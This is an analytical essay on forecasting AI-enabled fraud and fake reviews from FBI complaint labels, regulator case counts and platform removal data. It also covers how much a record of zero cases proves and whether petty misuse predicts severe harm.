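Forecasters have underestimated these totals before. The FBI received 351,937 complaints in 2018, and the Good Judgment Open crowd gave a 70% chance that the 2019 total would fall between 375,000 and 425,000. The total was higher, an outcome the crowd had given a 7% chance. Losses also jumped in 2019, from $2.7 billion to more than $3.5 billion. The crowd did better on a yes-or-no question about 2022 losses, where Good Judgment Open shows 81% on the right answer. Forecasts of totals under the AI label should use a wide range because they have far less history to draw on.

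### A worked example

Four things can change the number of labelled complaints. Volume is the total number of complaints, and AI use is the share in which the fraudster used AI. Recognition is the share of those victims who notice the AI and mention it. Enforcement effort covers how hard the record-keeper looks. For the FBI, this includes its choice of search terms, because the bureau told The Register that it identifies AI complaints from "complainants' statements and keywords", as the website Shadow AI Watch reports. Ignoring wrong labels:

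next year's labelled complaints = this year's × growth in volume × growth in AI use × growth in recognition × growth in enforcement effort

If volume grows 17% again and one of the other three factors doubles, the forecast is 22,364 × 1.17 × 2, or about 52,000 complaints mentioning AI. The table shows how little we can learn from that number. It assumes that fraudsters used AI in 10% of 2025 complaints (about 101,000) and that 22% of those victims mentioned it. Both rates are invented, but multiplying them gives the published 2.2%.

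| What changes in 2026, besides volume | Complaints in which the fraudster used AI | Victims of AI fraud who mention it | Labelled complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 118,000 | 22% | 26,000 |
| Fraudsters use AI twice as often | 236,000 | 22% | 52,000 |
| Victims mention AI twice as often | 118,000 | 44% | 52,000 |
| AI use and mentions each rise 41% | 167,000 | 31% | 52,000 |

A forecast of 52,000 would be correct in each of the last three rows, even though AI fraud more than doubles in one and grows only as fast as all complaints in another.

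The number of FBI complaints that mention AI could grow a lot without any change in what fraudsters do. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed a random sample of 5,173 American adults and asked those whose households had lost money to a scam in 2025 whether it involved AI or a deepfake. They said yes for 12% of the scams, more than five times the 2.2% of complaints that the FBI labelled as involving AI. The two groups differ, since the FBI also takes complaints from people who lost nothing. But much of the gap is probably because Gallup asked about AI directly, while people filling in the FBI's form have to bring it up themselves. If the FBI had asked the same question in 2025 and also got 12%, it would have labelled about 121,000 complaints.

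Use of the AI label could also fall while AI use rises. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that as AI becomes routine, individual incidents may attract less coverage. Victims may also stop mentioning AI to the FBI if they assume that chatbots write every sales message.

Monthly figures would help to separate the effect of publicity from real changes in misuse, because annual totals hide short spikes. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes a model that divides incident counts by a measure of exposure, corrects for reporting delays, and uses Google search trends to identify spikes caused by publicity. Applied to the FBI's complaints, the model might show labels jumping in the weeks after a famous deepfake and then dropping back, which would suggest that publicity caused the increase.

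For the report on 2026, a reasonable central forecast is about 35,000 labelled complaints. If total complaints grow at their usual 5% and the AI share doesn't change, the figure is about 23,500. Growth at the two rates seen for the cryptocurrency label gives 28,000 and 44,000. If total complaints rise another 17% and the AI share doubles, the figure is 52,000. Given how badly the 2019 crowd did, a sensible judgement is a one-in-six chance of a figure above 52,000 and the same chance of one below 23,500. The forecaster should also write down in advance how much of any increase to attribute to each of the four causes. Otherwise, a forecast of 52,000 that is right by luck will look like proof that fraudsters doubled their use of AI.

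### When the rules change

Extrapolating from a series of enforcement records assumes that its publisher keeps counting the same things in the same way and with the same enforcement powers. If any of these changes, a forecast based on the earlier figures is unreliable.

According to the FBI's tables, people over 60 filed 2,856 phishing complaints in 2023, 23,252 in 2024 and 48,064 in 2025. Their share of all phishing complaints rose from 1% to 12% to 25%, while the total fell by more than a third. Phishers were surely targeting older people before 2024, so a change in how people filed these complaints, or in how the bureau sorted them, is a much likelier explanation. The FBI doesn't comment on the increase.

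The FTC's reversal of the Rytr order was political. It removed the only entry in the American record of orders against AI toolmakers and made another less likely. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025) interprets the decision as a sign that the agency will want evidence of consumer harm before it uses its unfairness power. More reversals may follow, since a lawyer at Frankfurt Kurnit counted more reopened orders in 2025 than in any earlier year. The sensible forecast is therefore close to zero new FTC orders against the makers of review generators while the present policy lasts, even if AI-written fake reviews multiply.

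Britain's CMA gained the power to impose fines in April 2025. It imposed about two and a half times as much in fines in the six months to October 2026 as in the whole of the first year. Because investigations take time to finish, this fivefold rise in the annual rate is poor evidence that misconduct grew as fast. The number of investigations the CMA had opened rose only from 14 to 20 between April and October 2026.

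None of the fines was for reviews, so the best available base rate comes from the CMA's own pricing cases. It settled seven of the eight within eleven months of opening them. At that pace, four of the five review cases would be over by the end of February 2027. That looks optimistic, because the first big pricing settlement took about five months, and the CMA had settled none of the review cases more than six months after opening them. New rules on subscriptions, due in January, will also take up staff time. At least one fine over reviews by the end of 2027 is still more likely than not. The first such fine would raise the count from zero, but it would not show whether fake reviews have increased.

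When a platform changes its rules, its removal counts from before and after the change may not be comparable. If Trustpilot adopted Yelp's ban on outside AI tools and flagged the same share of submissions as Yelp, it would report about 1.6 million removals of AI-written text in the first year, up from zero, even if reviewers wrote the same things. AI companies' ban reports have the same weakness because, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns, the companies may change their criteria for detecting and reporting misuse.

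### What zero cases can prove

Regulators' records often show no cases involving AI. How strongly this suggests that AI wasn't used depends on how often the regulator would have found it if it had been. Suppose a regulator has closed fifty fake-review cases, none of which mentions AI. Before looking at them, a forecaster thought it equally likely that AI was used in a fifth of such cases or in none.

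If the regulator identifies AI in only 5% of the cases that involve it, each case has a 1% chance (20% × 5%) of entering the record as an AI case. The chance of fifty without one is 0.99 multiplied by itself fifty times, or about 60%. If nobody used AI, a blank record is certain. Bayes' rule, which updates a belief according to how well each possibility predicted the evidence, then gives

0.60 / (0.60 + 1) = 38%

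as the new probability that AI was used in a fifth of cases. Fifty blank cases have moved the forecaster only from 50% to 38%. The same fifty cases would be close to conclusive if the regulator were good at finding AI.

| Share of AI cases in which the regulator identifies the AI | Chance of fifty blanks if AI was used in a fifth of cases | Probability of that after seeing fifty blanks |
|---|---|---|
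| 1% | 90% | 48% |
| 5% | 60% | 38% |
| 20% | 13% | 11% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Real regulators are probably near the top of the table, because they can prove that a review is fake without establishing whether AI wrote it. Fake reviews don't get into public incident databases any more easily. According to Mengesha and colleagues, harm is most likely to be recorded when it is dramatic, new, obviously caused by AI and suffered by a vocal English-speaking victim, and a batch of fake kettle reviews has none of these features.

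### Which indicators to trust

An indicator is useful for forecasting misuse if little else can move it. This ranking runs from best to worst.

| Indicator | What else moves it | What exists by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated random samples | Sampling error, mistakes in judging each item, the wording of questions | Household surveys of fraud; no repeated sample of fake reviews |
| Test purchases | The tester's choice of sellers and brokers | One-off tests by Which? |
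| Sweeps of a fixed panel of businesses | What staff look for, and businesses learning that someone is watching | One CMA sweep of review policies |
| Removal rates with denominators | Better software, new rules | Trustpilot, Tripadvisor, Yelp and, roughly, Google |
| Complaint labels | Awareness, willingness to report, the form and the keywords | One year of the FBI's AI label |
| Case counts | Budgets, laws, politics, the regulator's taste in cases | FTC, CMA and Singapore |

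Random samples come first because they can include misuse that no one has reported and software hasn't detected. They can show a trend only if the question stays the same. Aspen Institute's *A Pervasive Threat* (2025) reports that 33% of American adults had experienced a scam in the prior year, while Gallup found that 6% were scammed out of money in 2025. Most of the difference probably comes from what each survey counted, not from a four-fifths drop in scams.

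The samples also have to be large. Gallup's 12% for AI is based on roughly 500 accounts of scams, so its margin of error is about three percentage points. If a repeat survey found 15%, the rise could be chance, while 24% would be a clear increase. Because the answers are still victims' impressions, such a survey would measure AI use and awareness together, as the FBI's label does, but it wouldn't be affected by who decides to complain. For reviews, researchers can avoid relying on victims by sampling published reviews and examining the accounts that posted them.

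Test purchases rank second because the tester knows whether each item is genuine. Repeating the Which? test every year would show whether filters were improving. Combining the results with a platform's removal count would also give an estimate of how many fakes people try to post. A British tester would also have to make sure the test didn't break the ban on commissioning fake reviews, which took effect in April 2025.

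Sweeps could do nearly as well if the regulator returned to the same businesses each time and examined their reviews as well as their policies. It would have to keep counting businesses that had closed or left the site, since dropping them would make the remaining group look more honest every year. Removal rates are less useful for forecasting because better software can raise them even as shoppers see fewer fakes. Complaint labels share these problems and also depend on what the victim was aware of. Case counts help predict what a regulator will do next, but they are a very poor guide to what sellers are doing.

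### Does petty misuse say anything about severe misuse?

Some people conclude more broadly that AI misuse is mostly cheap, familiar and within the reach of existing controls. The UK government made the broadest claim of this kind in 2023, when it forecast that AI would mostly amplify existing risks. Solaiman and colleagues and Trustpilot's Grant Smith argued more narrowly that platforms' defences don't depend on the text. Both claims fit most of the evidence on reviews up to 2024.

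Others hold that the records lag behind misuse and reveal little about rare, severe harm. Brundage and colleagues warned in 2018 that AI would make possible some attacks that people could not carry out without it. Mengesha and colleagues note that governments may suppress information about terrorism-related incidents for national security reasons, an additional obstacle that does not apply to fake reviews.

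*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) points out that incident databases favour highly visible events, so the absence of a recorded catastrophe is much better evidence that none happened than the absence of a recorded fake product review. But even a reliable record of no catastrophes would be a weak basis for forecasting. Suppose there had been no catastrophic misuse in the four years since ChatGPT's release. If such events happened at random, once every sixteen months on average, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in four years. At an average of one a decade, the chance would be 67%. Four years without a catastrophe would therefore rule out little except a very high rate, and today's models are far more capable than those of 2022, which makes the past record a weaker guide still.

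Recording more petty cases doesn't improve the estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Another million recorded fake reviews would make the estimated rate of fake reviews more precise, but wouldn't lengthen the period in which a catastrophe could have happened. Even within ordinary fraud, you can't reliably predict costly cases from common ones. The median loss in Gallup's survey was $500, but the mean was $5,578 because a few victims lost tens of thousands of dollars. A survey that missed those few would badly underestimate total losses, and a catastrophe would be a far more extreme outlier.

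The controls also differ. Google can improve its filters because it blocks hundreds of millions of reviews a year and sees many of its mistakes. A bank can sometimes reverse a payment. Nobody can practice like that against an event that has never happened, and some harm can't be undone. In the Rytr case, Ferguson objected that the FTC speculated about injury without alleging any. That is a defensible rule for reviews, where the agency can wait for proof of harm and still act in time to help later customers, but waiting for proof of irreversible harm would mean acting too late.

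The strongest argument for applying the lesson of fake reviews to mass harm is that writing may not be the bottleneck in either. Writing was a small part of the work behind a fake review, so making it easier changed little. If the hard part of causing mass harm is getting materials or practical skill, easier writing might change little there too. This could well be true of some harms, but fake reviews can't show which. On Deezer, where AI removed the main obstacle to making a song, the number of tracks rose sharply. To find out which pattern a severe harm would follow, researchers need to test how much a model helps people with the hard steps, which scam counts don't measure.

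People who stress the limits of the records can defend any alarming forecast by saying that the records lag, so they ought to say what they expect to see and by when. Reports required under the EU's AI Act may offer new evidence. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), the Act requires companies whose models pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the authorities, and a draft code of practice asked signatories to include the chain of events and the root cause. Forecasts about those reports would be far more relevant to severe misuse than forecasts about complaints to the FBI, if the authorities published enough to check them.

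### What would make forecasts checkable

The FBI could do the most with the least effort by publishing monthly counts of AI-labelled complaints, the keywords it uses, and the results of checking a random sample of the labels. It should also keep the asterisk. Consumer regulators have no equivalent, so when a case doesn't mention AI, a reader can't tell whether nobody used it or nobody checked. Regulators could fix this by adding a line to each case summary that says whether AI use was found, not found or not examined. For sweeps, they should publish how they chose the businesses and how many passed.

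Platforms would have to release the number of items submitted, removals broken down by reason, and the number of removals they later reversed. They should also sample published reviews every year, as Which? has urged. The useful data from AI companies are the number of accounts banned for fraud in each period, the number of active accounts, and the dates when detection methods changed. *Quantifying Automation Risk* recommends recording near misses, which are failures caught before they did damage. Content moderation has no system for reporting them as standardised as aviation's, which is mature and confidential. A chatbot's refusal to write a scam script would be a near miss.

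Every publisher that changes its method should run the old and new versions side by side for a year. If Trustpilot ran its old fraud-detection models on a random sample of 2025 submissions, it could estimate how much of that year's jump in removals came from the new models.
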